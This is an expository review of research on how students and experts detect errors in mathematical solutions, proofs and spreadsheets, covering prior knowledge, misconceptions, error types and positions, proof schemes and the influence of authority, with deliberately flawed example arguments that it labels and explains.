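Knowing the subject also gives a reader some idea of what the answer should look like. If another student adds 50% and 30% to get 80%, someone used to percentages can reject the answer without reading the steps, because a city's smoking rate cannot be higher than the rates of both groups in it. But this doesn't help with the answer of 40%, which is plausible, or with a bad proof of a true theorem, where the conclusion looks right.

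Knowledge may also free up working memory, the limited amount of information people can keep in mind at once. Someone checking the smoking problem has to remember four percentages and which group each belongs to, recall how such a problem should be solved, and compare that with what the student wrote. A reader who has solved many similar problems recognises a weighted average as a single familiar idea, which leaves more attention for the comparison. This benefit is hard to separate from that of knowing more facts, since people who have solved many similar problems also tend to know more facts.

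### When the reader shares the author's mistake

A novice can also have wrong beliefs about a subject. Some children treat the digits after a decimal point as a separate whole number, so they think 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* calls these children whole number thinkers and says they are likely to expect 4.10 to come after 4.9.

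Suppose one of these children checks a classmate's solution that reads "25 is more than 7, so 0.25 is more than 0.7". The child may infer exactly the warrant the classmate had in mind, agree with it, and see that the answer matches what they expected. The child then accepts the solution, despite having done everything a careful reader should do.

The same child would think a correct solution was wrong, and so would accept flawed solutions to such questions and reject sound ones. That is worse than guessing, so d′ would be negative. Telling the child to read more carefully would not help.

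The misconception can last because it often gives the right answer. For example, comparing 0.45 and 0.32 as if they were 45 and 32 correctly shows which is larger. The University of Melbourne's *Whole Number thinking* warns that lessons which mostly use decimals of equal length never challenge the mistake. It reports that in an Australian sample, about 35% of Year 4 pupils and about 3% of Year 10 pupils thought this way. So if a Year 4 pupil with this misconception swaps homework with a random classmate, there is roughly a one in three chance that the classmate will see nothing wrong.

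Teaching does not always remove such beliefs quickly. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (Durkin, 2012), 342 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils spent about two hours studying and explaining examples with a partner. Afterwards, about 36% were still highly confident when they made errors.

### Learning from errors and finding them

Much of the research on prior knowledge and errors asks whether people learn more when teachers show them incorrect solutions. In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl gave students worked examples in probability. Some students saw only correct solutions, while others saw a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, with or without the errors marked. Students who already knew some probability did better on unfamiliar problems after studying the mixture, but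 those who knew little did better after seeing only correct solutions. The students who knew little coped better with incorrect solutions when the errors were marked.

The obvious explanation is that the weaker students could not find the errors and so had nothing to learn from. But this is an inference, because the benefit was in solving later problems, not detecting errors.

Heemsoth and Heinze (2014), in *The impact of incorrect examples on learning fractions*, found a similar pattern among 195 sixth-grade pupils. The more advanced pupils learned more about fractions by reflecting on incorrect examples, while pupils with little prior knowledge learned more from correct ones. Overall, the incorrect examples built more "negative knowledge", or knowledge of which strategies and ideas are wrong. Negative knowledge is closer to error detection than knowledge of fractions is, but a pupil might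 know that a strategy is wrong and still overlook it in someone else's work.

Research on algebra suggests the opposite. *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023) describes a 2016 study by Christina Barbieri and Julie Booth in which incorrect examples particularly helped students with low prior knowledge. Barbieri and Booth suggested that the examples drew these students' attention to the parts of a problem that might be wrong. If so, the students did not find the errors entirely on their own.

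In Barbieri and Booth's later experiment (2020), 206 pupils in algebra classes solved problems, and some also studied worked examples. Of those who studied examples, one group explained errors in incorrect solutions, another explained correct solutions, and a third read correct solutions and considered a mistake that someone might make. All three groups came to understand the features of equations better than the pupils who only solved problems, but only the group that explained actual errors became better at solving equations. This experiment also measured later learning, so it does not show whether the pupils would have noticed the errors by themselves.

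The results for decimals are mixed too. Durkin's thesis study, *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning* (2009; published with Bethany Rittle-Johnson in 2012), found that 74 pupils learned more by comparing correct and incorrect examples than by comparing two correct ones. Her larger study of 342 pupils found no overall benefit from incorrect examples. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* found a weak average benefit for learning of 0.136 standard deviations across 42 papers.

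Differences in how much help each study gave with finding the error might explain these conflicts. This explanation would fit the probability and algebra results, but the studies also differ in subject, age and teaching method, so it is far from certain.

*Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* tested this more directly by measuring how accurately 128 novice students detected and corrected errors in example programs. Some programs contained syntactic errors, such as a missing bracket, which break the grammar of the programming language. Others contained semantic errors, such as stopping a count one item too early, which leave the grammar intact but make the program do the wrong thing. The students corrected syntactic errors fairly accurately and learned more as a result. They found the semantic errors too difficult to detect and fix, and these errors had no effect on their learning.

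This supports the idea that novices gain little from errors they cannot find. It also suggests which knowledge they lack. A reader who knows one rule can spot a missing bracket, but to see that a program stops too early, they need to understand what it is meant to do and what it actually does. However, the experiment compared types of error, not people with different amounts of knowledge.

### Which knowledge predicts good checking?

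In *Proof validation aspects and cognitive student prerequisites in undergraduate mathematics*, Sommerhoff, Ufer and Kollar (2016) compared 66 mathematics students who had finished their first semester. They asked the students to judge four purported proofs that the product of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3. The students accepted the sound proof 82% of the time. They rejected the three flawed ones 52% of the time on average, which is close to the rates in the earlier studies of undergraduates.

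One of the flawed arguments, shortened here from the version in Sommerhoff's 2017 doctoral thesis, runs as follows:

1. Let a be any integer. The product is a(a + 1)(a + 2).
2. Multiplied out, this is a³ + 3a² + 2a.
3. The coefficients add up to 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.
4. Since 6 is divisible by 3, so is the product.

Step 4 relies on an unstated rule that an expression is divisible by 3 whenever its coefficients add up to a multiple of 3. The rule is false, because the coefficients of a² + 2a add up to 3 but the expression equals 8 when a is 2. Adding up the coefficients is the same as setting a to 1, so the argument only proves that 1 × 2 × 3 is divisible by 3.

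The theorem is true, because one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, so the conclusion gives readers no reason to suspect the argument. A little knowledge might even make the error harder to spot, because many people remember from school that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and the false rule sounds similar. Only 45% of the students rejected this argument.

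Sommerhoff and colleagues also gave the students tests or questionnaires on six possible influences. Three were specific to mathematics:

- **Conceptual knowledge** covers facts, theorems, and mathematical objects and their properties.
- **Procedural knowledge** is knowing how to carry out mathematical methods.
- **Strategic knowledge** is recognising which features of a problem call for which method.

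The other three were general: drawing inferences from if–then statements, solving non-mathematical problems, and metacognitive awareness, which is how well people monitor and direct their own thinking.

When the researchers analysed all six factors together, only conceptual knowledge and metacognitive awareness predicted how well students judged the proofs, with similar standardised coefficients (0.39 and 0.33). Conceptual knowledge made the most difference for an argument with a faulty overall structure, which only 23% of students rejected, and less for one that merely generalised from examples, which 86% rejected. Knowing the subject seems to have helped most with the flaw that was hardest to find.

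The result for metacognitive awareness looks less secure. Sommerhoff, Kollar and Ufer (2025), in *Undergraduate students' mathematical proof skills*, studied the same six influences on how well 64 first-year students constructed and validated proofs. Conceptual knowledge was again crucial, but none of the general abilities significantly predicted performance once the analysis accounted for mathematical knowledge. The two samples are similar enough that they may overlap, so the agreement about conceptual knowledge may not be an independent replication.

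Conceptual knowledge may matter because readers need it to understand a proof. Neuhaus-Eckhardt, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Proof comprehension, proof validation, & proof construction*, tested 153 mathematics students and found that comprehending and validating proofs were best described as a single skill. Constructing proofs was a separate but closely related skill.

The six influences did not include knowledge of what makes a proof acceptable, such as knowing that a proof must not assume what it sets out to prove. Sommerhoff, Kollar and Ufer (2021), in *Supporting Mathematical Argumentation and Proof Skills*, call this methodological knowledge and consider it particularly essential for constructing and validating proofs. But the two studies cannot show whether it matters more or less than knowledge of the topic.

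There is weak evidence that knowing the subject helps. In the 2016 study, some students marked a flawed proof as correct even though their explanations showed that they had spotted its weakness. They may not have realised that the weakness made the proof invalid. Sommerhoff and colleagues also raise the possibility that the students thought a similar argument would work.

### Can general ability make up for not knowing the subject?

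General reasoning did not predict good checking in these studies, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone tested was studying mathematics at university, so the sample probably lacked the weakest reasoners. A study of 64 people would also fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 about one time in three.

Braithwaite and Shrager tested a broader group of 103 undergraduates recruited through a psychology department. The students solved probability problems and worked through geometric proofs in which every claim was already written down. They supplied the warrants by choosing the reason for each claim from a list. The researchers recorded how often the students reasoned logically in what they said as they worked.

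Students who did more of this reasoning were more accurate on both tasks, and those who did more of it in probability also tended to do more in geometry. So a general habit of reasoning things through seems to help, although these students were solving problems and justifying true claims, not looking for errors.

Some steps can be checked with almost no subject knowledge. In a 2022 study by Braithwaite with the same geometry task, the right reason for some claims was that the problem had stated them at the start. Students got 24% of these items wrong, though they could have answered them by looking back at the problem.

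General reasoning is limited, however, because valid logic can start from false premises. Braithwaite and Shrager found students who reasoned this way in both probability and geometry. The child who thinks that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 does the same, reasoning correctly from the false premise that the digits after the point are whole numbers. A historian who reasons well might notice that two lines of a calculus solution contradict each other, but couldn't tell that the solution had misstated a theorem without looking the theorem up or testing it on an example.

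Expertise can even seem to be a handicap when people work with AI. *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Chen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 95 people, some of them experienced tutors and others who had never tutored, judged whether tutors had praised students' work appropriately. When an AI system offered recommendations, the people without tutoring experience judged more accurately than the experienced tutors because they followed the AI more closely. The experienced tutors often overrode correct recommendations.

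This does not mean the novices were better at finding the AI's mistakes. The AI alone was right 88% of the time, more often than people working with it, so anyone who accepted every recommendation unread would have scored higher than the average participant. Whether praise is appropriate is also more open to dispute than whether 42% of a city smokes, so some of the tutors' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements with the answer key.

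## Which errors are missed most, and does their place matter?

People seem to catch slips of arithmetic more often than most other errors. They do worse when something is missing, or when every line is fine but the argument proves the wrong thing. The following claim is useful for comparing these errors, because there are many ways to prove it badly:

*If n is an odd whole number, then n² + 3 is a multiple of 4.*

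A sound proof starts with n = 2k + 1, where k is a whole number. Then n² + 3 = 4k² + 4k + 4 = 4(k² + k + 1), which is a multiple of 4. Each argument in the table is a failed attempt to prove the same claim.

| Type of error | Faulty argument | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slip of arithmetic | n = 2k + 1, so n² + 3 = 4k² + 4k + 4 = 4(k² + k + 4). | The last bracket should end in 1, not 4. |
| Misread quantity | n = 2k + 1, so (n + 3)² = (2k + 4)² = 4(k + 2)². | The claim is about n² + 3, not (n + 3)². |
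| False warrant | n² and 3 are both odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is a multiple of 4. | 1 + 5 = 6, which is not a multiple of 4. |
| Missing case | n = 4k + 1, so n² + 3 = 16k² + 8k + 4 = 4(4k² + 2k + 1). | The argument leaves out 3, 7, 11 and every other odd number of the form 4k + 3. |
| Circular argument | Let n² + 3 = 4m. Then n² = 4m − 3, so n² + 3 = 4m, a multiple of 4. | The first line assumes the claim. |
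| Proof of the converse | Let n² + 3 be a multiple of 4. Then n² + 3 is even, so n² is odd, so n is odd. | The argument starts from the conclusion and ends at the assumption. |

A reader can find the slip by multiplying out one bracket, and the false warrant by trying a few pairs of odd numbers. The other four arguments contain no false calculation. Testing the claim with values of n doesn't help with any of the six, because the claim is true.

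### Why checking each line is not enough

A reader who checks locally asks whether each line follows from the earlier lines and known facts. Selden and Selden (1995), in *Unpacking the Logic of Mathematical Statements*, treat this as only one part of validation. The other part is judging whether the argument proves the stated theorem and not a different one. Each line of the converse argument in the table follows from the one before, but the argument doesn't prove the stated theorem.

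A reader makes the second judgment by comparing the theorem with the argument's top-level logical structure, which Selden and Selden call the proof framework. For the claim above, a direct proof should start by supposing that n is odd and end with n² + 3 being a multiple of 4. Someone who can't follow the algebra can still check the first and last lines against this pattern. This comparison is enough to reject the converse argument, and it should raise doubts about the circular one, although "let n² + 3 = 4m" resembles a line that only introduces notation.

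Novices often seem to fail at this second part or not attempt it, though Selden and Selden thought it was usually the easier one. For example, most of Inglis and Alcock's first-year students accepted the proof of the converse, and few of Sommerhoff and colleagues' students rejected the argument with a faulty overall structure.

Some students may be unable to work out what a proof has to show. Selden and Selden asked 61 students on courses that introduce proofs to rewrite informal mathematical statements to make their logic explicit. For example, "a function is continuous whenever it is differentiable" means "for every function, if it is differentiable, then it is continuous". Only 8.5% of attempts succeeded with simplified calculus statements, and 5% with statements from real textbooks. A student who reads "whenever" the wrong way round will look for a proof of the converse. Selden and Selden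 infer that these students could not reliably validate proofs, but did not observe them validating any. The claim about n² + 3 is also easier to read, because it is already in "if … then" form.

A missing case causes a different problem for the local checker, who can only check lines that exist. To notice that the argument in the table leaves out 3, 7 and 11, a reader has to work out which numbers it should cover and compare that list with the text. An expert may have the list in mind before reading, but a novice usually has to take it from the solution, which omits the missing case.

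### Slips, wrong methods and skipped steps

In 1984 Carl Martin Allwood published a study of students who talked aloud as they solved statistics problems. According to Panko's *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), the students made 327 errors. About six in ten were execution errors, such as calculation mistakes, and the students caught 83% of these without prompting. They caught 48% of errors in the choice of solution method and 25% of higher-level mathematical errors. They caught none of the steps they had skipped.

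These differences changed the mix of errors that remained. Skipped steps were 9% of the errors that students made, but 29% of those left at the end. The share of execution errors fell from about 60% to 29%. So a finished solution may contain relatively few of the errors that people are good at finding, because the author has already removed most of them.

*Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) reports an earlier experiment in which solvers caught 25 of their 56 errors, most often by noticing that a calculation had produced an extreme value. A misplaced decimal point can produce an obviously wrong answer, such as an average height of 17 metres, but a wrong choice of method tends to produce a plausible one.

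Proofreading shows a similar pattern. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that people find roughly 85% to 95% of misspellings that are not words, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that form real words, such as "love" for "live". Errors seem easiest to spot when the result looks wrong even out of context.

Allwood's students were checking their own work, which probably matters most for skipped steps. Someone who leaves out a step because they never thought of it will not think of it on rereading either. A fresh reader might, so the figure of zero may not apply to people checking a stranger's solution.

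### What spreadsheet inspectors miss

In spreadsheet experiments, people look for errors in other people's work. A spreadsheet resembles a long worked solution, since each formula uses the results of earlier ones and a single error can make the final figure wrong. Raymond Panko, who has studied these errors since the 1990s, sorts them into mechanical errors (such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell), logic errors (such as using the wrong formula), and omissions.

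In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 undergraduates working alone found 63% of the eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. They then met in groups of three, which reported 83%. The groups only pooled errors that their members had already found. Panko (2006) notes in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* that most of the gain came from the errors that were hardest to detect. This would be expected if different readers miss different errors, since pooling adds little when everyone has already found an error.

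*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that the students found close to 90% of typing and pointing errors in short formulas, but far fewer mechanical errors in long formulas, logic errors and omissions. Slips are therefore not always easy to find, because the same wrong digit is harder to see in a long formula.

Panko later put the detection rate at 40% to 60% for errors in formulas and about zero for omissions and other faults in the overall model. He calls these numbers rough, and the zero looks too pessimistic. In a 2004 study by Warren Anderson, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. According to Aurigemma and Panko's *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), 58% of them found the error "omits a variable", and no other error was found more often. Far fewer found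 a faulty use of a lookup function (6%) or a problem with how the spreadsheet handled the year 2000 (2%).

Omissions probably differ in how much evidence they leave. If a spreadsheet's formula for total costs skips the rent row, a reader can still see the row, but if the author forgot about rent altogether, nothing on the sheet shows that it is missing. The missing case in the table above leaves no such evidence, but it would if the argument began, "Every odd number has the form 4k + 1 or 4k + 3." Spotting the errors that Anderson's inspectors missed most also seems to require knowing how particular functions behave, so what people miss depends on their knowledge as well as on the type of error.

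Studies of AI-written solutions usually test readers on some omissions but few faults of overall structure. For example, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used nine types of planted error, including missing steps but not circular arguments or proofs of the converse.

### An early error carried forward

Suppose a train covers 207 km in 2 hours 30 minutes, and a solution works out its average speed as follows:

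1. 2 hours 30 minutes is 2.3 hours.
2. The speed is 207 ÷ 2.3 = 90 km/h.
3. Check: 90 × 2.3 = 207, so the answer is right.

Thirty minutes is half an hour, so the time is 2.5 hours and the speed is 82.8 km/h. The arithmetic in steps 2 and 3 is correct, but it uses the wrong number from step 1. The check was bound to succeed because it uses the same wrong number as the step it checks. The wrong answer also looks tidier than the right one. If the solution went on for ten more lines to work out the fuel used and its cost, a reader who had missed the error in step 1 would find all of them consistent with it.

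Long solutions are more likely to go wrong because errors carry forward and even a small chance of error at each step adds up. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, cites inspections of 85 working spreadsheets that found errors in 94% of them.

If later lines consistently build on an error, a reader who checks each line only against the lines before it can catch the error only where it first appears. But later lines can expose an early error. If the solution had converted 2 hours 30 minutes to 230 hours, the train's speed would have come out at 0.9 km/h, and most readers would have gone back to look for the mistake. An early error may therefore be easier or harder to notice than a late one, depending on whether it leads to an absurd result.

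### Early or late, near or far

Very little direct evidence shows how an error's position in a derivation affects readers. A good test would put the same error in line 2 of one version of a solution and line 8 of another, and keep everything else as similar as possible. The flawed arguments in the proof experiments differed in both the type of error and its place, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Aurigemma and Panko noted in 2010 that researchers who plant errors in spreadsheets still needed to understand how position affects visibility.

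Research on prose suggests that late errors may be easier to miss. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, asked readers to search for contradictions between adjacent sentences. Some readers missed a contradiction and still rated their understanding of the text as high, which the researchers called an illusion of knowing. These illusions were more frequent when the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text. Perhaps readers had settled on an interpretation by then, or were paying less attention. But the measure combines missing a contradiction with feeling confident, so it does not show how often readers missed contradictions overall.

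Software inspectors also find a smaller share of errors when they have to check too much code at once, which would fit with their attention flagging. But this does not show whether the errors they miss are near the end. Tiredness is unlikely to matter much in a short proof.

Distance probably matters too because, as Markman concluded, readers have to compare two statements to notice that they conflict. If a solution says in line 1 that k is a whole number and sets k equal to ½ in line 9, a reader has to remember line 1 or look back at it. The comparison should be easier when the two lines are adjacent, but Glenberg and colleagues' readers missed contradictions between adjacent sentences even when they were looking for them.

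Distance also doesn't matter when a step conflicts only with something the reader has to know already, as "2.3 hours" does in the train example. *Comprehension monitoring strategies for the detection of contradictions in Science texts* reports a study of three groups of students who read physics texts, some of which contradicted themselves while others contradicted what the students already knew. The students' ratings of their own understanding were often a poor guide to how well they did.

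Noticing a conflict may not lead a reader to reject the text. Otero and Campanario (1990), in *Comprehension evaluation and regulation in learning from science texts*, planted inconsistencies in science texts for secondary school students. They examined how far the students noticed them and, separately, what those who noticed did. A student who sees that two lines of a solution disagree still has to decide whether the author is wrong or they have misunderstood, and a novice has good reason to suspect that they have misunderstood.

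### In the set-up or in the working

The set-up of a solution turns the problem into equations or a plan, and the working carries out the plan. A reader can often check the working using only the solution, but has to go back to the problem to check the set-up.

One of Panko's tasks shows how easily people set up a problem wrongly. Students had to work out the cost of building two walls, and were told that crews of two would work three eight-hour days on either type of wall. The labour for one wall is 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours. Many students left out the crew size, the number of days or the hours per day, and omissions made up 53% of all errors in that experiment. The arithmetic in "3 × 8 = 24 hours of labour" is correct, so a reader will find the error only by comparing the solution with the problem, which gives the crew size.

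Aurigemma and Panko come closest to a direct comparison. They used errors that business students had made naturally while building spreadsheets from a written description, and had other students inspect the spreadsheets. The inspectors found 48% of planning errors, where the builder had the wrong idea before typing anything, and 69% of execution errors. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were only 16 execution errors, so it could be due to chance. Planning errors can also occur in the middle of the working, so the study compares types of error as much as places.

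In the same study, planning errors made up 84% of the natural errors, whereas people who plant errors tend to choose simple ones that are easy to define. If the same is true of worked solutions, experiments that plant mostly slips will overestimate how well readers find errors. But the study's overall detection rate was 56%, similar to the rates in experiments with planted errors, so the effect was too small to show there.

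Inspectors may also do badly with the set-up because they never see the problem. In a 2008 study by Powell, Baker and Lawson, inspectors received 50 company spreadsheets but did not discuss their purpose with the people who wrote them. Aurigemma and Panko suggest that this made planning errors harder to find. A student who checks only the lines of a classmate's solution, without rereading the question, is in the same position.

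### Wrong working, right answer

A solution can also contain an error and still end with the right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 26/64 into 2/4. Anyone who checks the first answer with a calculator will find that it is right and may well accept the solution.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who needs only the value of 16/64 loses nothing by accepting the solution, but a pupil who learns the method will get most other fractions wrong. A similar problem occurs in spreadsheets when a user types a number over a formula, which Panko calls hardwiring. The total is right until somebody changes the inputs. One survey found such errors in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets.

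## Do novices accept examples or authority as proof?

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes could defend the method with more examples. Crossing out the nines in 19/95 gives 1/5, and crossing out the sixes in 26/65 gives 2/5. Both answers are right, so a classmate may decide that this invalid method works. Another may accept it because an older brother taught it to him. Mathematics educators have long worried that many students treat examples and authority as proof. If they do, careful reading won't help them much to find errors, because they will look for examples or a trusted source instead of checking whether each step is valid.

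### Proof schemes

In 1998 Guershon Harel and Larry Sowder published an influential classification of what convinces students. They count an argument as a proof for someone if that person uses it to remove their own doubts or other people's, whether or not a mathematician would accept it. A person's proof scheme is the kind of evidence they rely on to remove these doubts. The table applies the main proof schemes to the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

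| Group | What persuades the reader | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| External | An authority | The textbook lists this as a theorem. |
| External | The look of a proof | Each line has a reason beside it, and the last line ends "as required". |
| External | Symbols, whatever they stand for | Let a be odd. Then a + a = 2a, which is even. |
| Empirical | Examples | 3 + 5 = 8, 9 + 11 = 20 and 27 + 41 = 68. |
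| Empirical | A picture | A drawing of five dots and three dots shows four pairs. |
| Deductive | Steps that must follow | The numbers are 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, so their sum is 2(j + k + 1). |

The argument with a + a uses one letter for both numbers, so it covers only an odd number added to itself. A reader who trusts anything that looks like algebra could easily miss this. Students also spend a larger share of their reading time on formulae than mathematicians do.

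A drawing of 5 + 3 dots can persuade people in two ways that the sum of two odd numbers is even. One reader sees that 5 + 3 is even and has checked a single case. Another deduces the general result by noticing that any odd number of dots leaves one over when paired up, and that the two left over make a final pair. A proof scheme therefore describes the reader's reasoning rather than the text, and a verdict of "correct" doesn't show which scheme the reader used.

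### Forty examples and an exception

The expression n² + n + 41 shows why examples cannot prove a general claim. Its value is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43 and 47. Somebody who had tested all 40 values might feel sure that the result is always prime, but when n is 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

The expression n² + n + 41 equals n(n + 1) + 41, so at n = 40 it is 40 × 41 + 41, or 41 × 41, which is not prime. It fails again at n = 41, where all three terms are multiples of 41. A single exception refutes the claim, and a reader who asks where the claim is most likely to fail could find one at the first attempt, while someone who works upwards from 0 needs 41 attempts.

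### What trainee teachers and pupils accept

In *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers* (1989), Martin and Harel asked 101 trainee primary school teachers to judge arguments for either a familiar or an unfamiliar statement. For each statement, more than half accepted an argument from examples as a valid proof. More than 60% accepted a correct deduction. However, 38% also accepted a false deduction for the familiar statement, and 52% did so for the unfamiliar one.

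The trainees rejected the false deductions 62% and 48% of the time, but they also rejected the correct ones up to 40% of the time. On the unfamiliar statement, they may have done little better than guess. According to Weber, they often judged an argument more by its form than its content. They would accept a flawed argument in the two-column layout of American school geometry, with statements on the left and reasons on the right, but reject a valid proof written as a paragraph.

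Over a third of the trainees accepted both the examples and the correct deduction. If half accept one argument, 60% accept the other, and the two judgments are independent, 30% will accept both. So the trainees who accepted the examples don't seem to have been any less open to deduction. They apparently considered both arguments good, while a mathematician would accept only the deduction.

School pupils may prefer one kind of argument for themselves and another for their teacher. In 2000, Lulu Healy and Celia Hoyles published a study of nearly 2,500 UK pupils aged 14 and 15. According to *Semantic contamination and mathematical proof* (Mejía-Ramos and Inglis, 2010), the pupils mostly chose examples or explanations in words when asked which argument was closest to their own approach, but mostly chose algebra when asked which would get the best mark.

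This could mean that the pupils recognised a proof but couldn't write one, or that they had learned what teachers reward, which would be an external proof scheme. The question about marks doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a pupil who understands the algebra and one who admires it without understanding it will give the same answer.

*How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014) reports that when the pupils wrote their own arguments, 34% of responses for a familiar claim and 43% for an unfamiliar one relied on examples, and that most of the pupils knew such arguments have limits. In a 2009 study of about 400 American middle school pupils, the share of arguments from examples ranged from 36% to 81% across six tasks. These pupils used examples more often when the statement was complicated, and the researchers suspected that deduction had been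 too hard for them. A pupil who gives examples may have no better argument and be hoping for partial marks.

In *Undergraduate Students' Understanding of Proof*, Stylianou, Blanton and Rotou (2015) gave 535 students at six American universities four arguments for each of several claims, such as that the sum of two even numbers is even. None of the students had taken a course on proof. Surface features strongly influenced which arguments they chose, although many said they valued deductive proof.

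### Students who reject examples

Mathematics students seem to stop offering examples as proof during their degree. Weber and colleagues cite a 2001 study of more than 400 first-year university students in which roughly 40% of the responses were arguments from examples. In a 2010 study, 76 mathematics majors made 221 attempts at proofs, and only two relied on examples.

In 2010, Weber published interviews with 28 mathematics majors who had completed an introductory course on proof. He asked them to judge an argument based on examples. Only one found it fully convincing, and two thought it was an acceptable proof. When they explained their judgments, 26 of the 28 mentioned the limits of reasoning from examples.

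Yet many of these students accepted invalid deductive arguments. Knowing that a list of examples is not a proof did not help them with an argument that looked like a proof but contained a bad step. The rule about examples is also much easier to teach, since a reader can apply it without following the mathematics. To reject an invalid deduction, the reader has to find an error in its content.

The results for the trainee teachers and the mathematics majors may differ because the majors had chosen the subject and had just taken a course that presumably taught them not to accept examples as proof. People who have never taken such a course are probably more like the trainees. They may both accept examples as proof and miss bad deductions, and correcting the first problem would not correct the second.

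### Convinced or proved?

Someone can find an argument convincing and still think that it isn't a proof. Mejía-Ramos and Inglis call an argument convincing if it raises the reader's belief in the conclusion above some threshold, and valid if the reader thinks it meets the standards of the mathematical community. For example, forty primes in a row might convince someone that a pattern always holds, even if they know that the examples don't prove it.

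In a study published in 1999, Judith Segal asked first-year undergraduates whether each argument convinced them personally and, separately, whether it proved the result. She told them that a proof is meant to persuade one's enemies, as opposed to one's friends or oneself. Midway through the year, more than half the students considered each argument from examples convincing but not a proof. If she had asked only whether the arguments convinced them, she might have concluded that most of them mistook examples for proof.

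In a 1982 study by Efraim Fischbein, high school students read a proof that n³ − n is always divisible by 6. Many accepted the proof but still wanted to try a large number to be sure. Weber and colleagues don't consider this irrational, because a reader who thinks a proof is valid may be mistaken.

A small change of wording can affect the answers. Mejía-Ramos and Inglis asked mathematics students at leading American universities either "Is the argument a proof of the claim?" or "Does the argument prove the claim?" They expected the noun to make people think about validity and the verb about conviction, because "proof" is more common in formal speech and "prove" in everyday speech. One experiment had 220 students and another had 241, and each student saw two arguments. The table gives the share who answered yes.

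| Argument | "Is … a proof?" | "Does … prove?" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture for the sum of a series | 46% | 60% |
| Picture for an inequality | 31% | 44% |
| Indirect proof about multiples of 3 | 83% | 92% |
| Direct proof about matrices | 91% | 90% |

The series was 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which adds up to 1/3. One way to picture this is to cut a square into quarters, shade one, leave two plain, and repeat the process on the last quarter without end. At every stage, one of the three quarters that aren't cut further is shaded, so the shaded part is a third of the square. Many people find such a picture compelling, but it leaves out the formal argument about limits.

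Each of the two differences for pictures is only just statistically significant, but it is unlikely that both are due to chance. The difference for the indirect proof was a surprise. That proof, adapted from the sound one in Selden and Selden's interviews, shows that if n is not a multiple of 3, then n² isn't either. Mejía-Ramos and Inglis suggest that a few students thought it proved this statement and not the original claim, though the two are logically equivalent.

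*How persuaded are you?* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2008) identifies at least five ways to interpret a question about how persuaded someone is by an argument, so people's answers can be hard to compare. In a later experiment, one mathematician gave an argument 2 out of 100 because it wasn't rigorous enough for a journal, while another gave it 80 because they would be surprised if the conclusion were false. The two may have interpreted the question differently rather than disagreed about the mathematics.

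A study that reports how many novices "accept" an argument is hard to interpret without the exact question they were asked. The trainee teachers had to judge whether arguments were mathematically correct. That question is fairly clear, but some may still have answered according to whether they believed the conclusion.

### An expert's name

Young pupils sometimes follow a teacher's cues even when their own answer is right. Weber and colleagues retell an episode from an American second-grade class, first published in 1996, in which a girl answered a question correctly but changed her mind when the teacher kept asking the class whether she was right. The teacher then asked her name several times, and when she gave the same answer every time, he told her to be just as firm about her mathematics.

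In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether an expert's name affects people who know much more mathematics. They asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates from highly ranked British universities to rate three arguments from 0 (not persuaded) to 100 (totally persuaded). For each argument, about half of the participants, chosen at random, learned where it came from.

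In the first argument, the mathematician Timothy Gowers reasoned that π probably contains a million sevens in a row because its digits behave like random digits. The second was a picture that J. E. Littlewood, a leading 20th-century mathematician, had offered as the only proof a certain theorem needed. The third was a textbook proof about the size of prime numbers. The table shows the average ratings.

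| Argument | Mathematicians, source hidden | Mathematicians, source named | Students, source hidden | Students, source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers on π | 36 | 46 | 46 | 51 |
| Littlewood's picture | 36 | 53 | 41 | 34 |
| Textbook proof | 82 | 80 | 74 | 75 |

Gowers's name raised the mathematicians' ratings by 10 points, and Littlewood's raised them by 17. Both effects appeared again in two experiments with 71 and 214 mathematicians. Naming the textbook made no difference. Naming the famous mathematician George Pólya as the author of a harder proof also made no difference, as its ratings averaged 78.7 with or without his name.

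The evidence about students is weaker. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that Gowers's name influenced students too, because it raised ratings in the two groups combined and the groups did not differ significantly. But the students' ratings rose by 5 points, about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. Littlewood's name, if anything, lowered their ratings.

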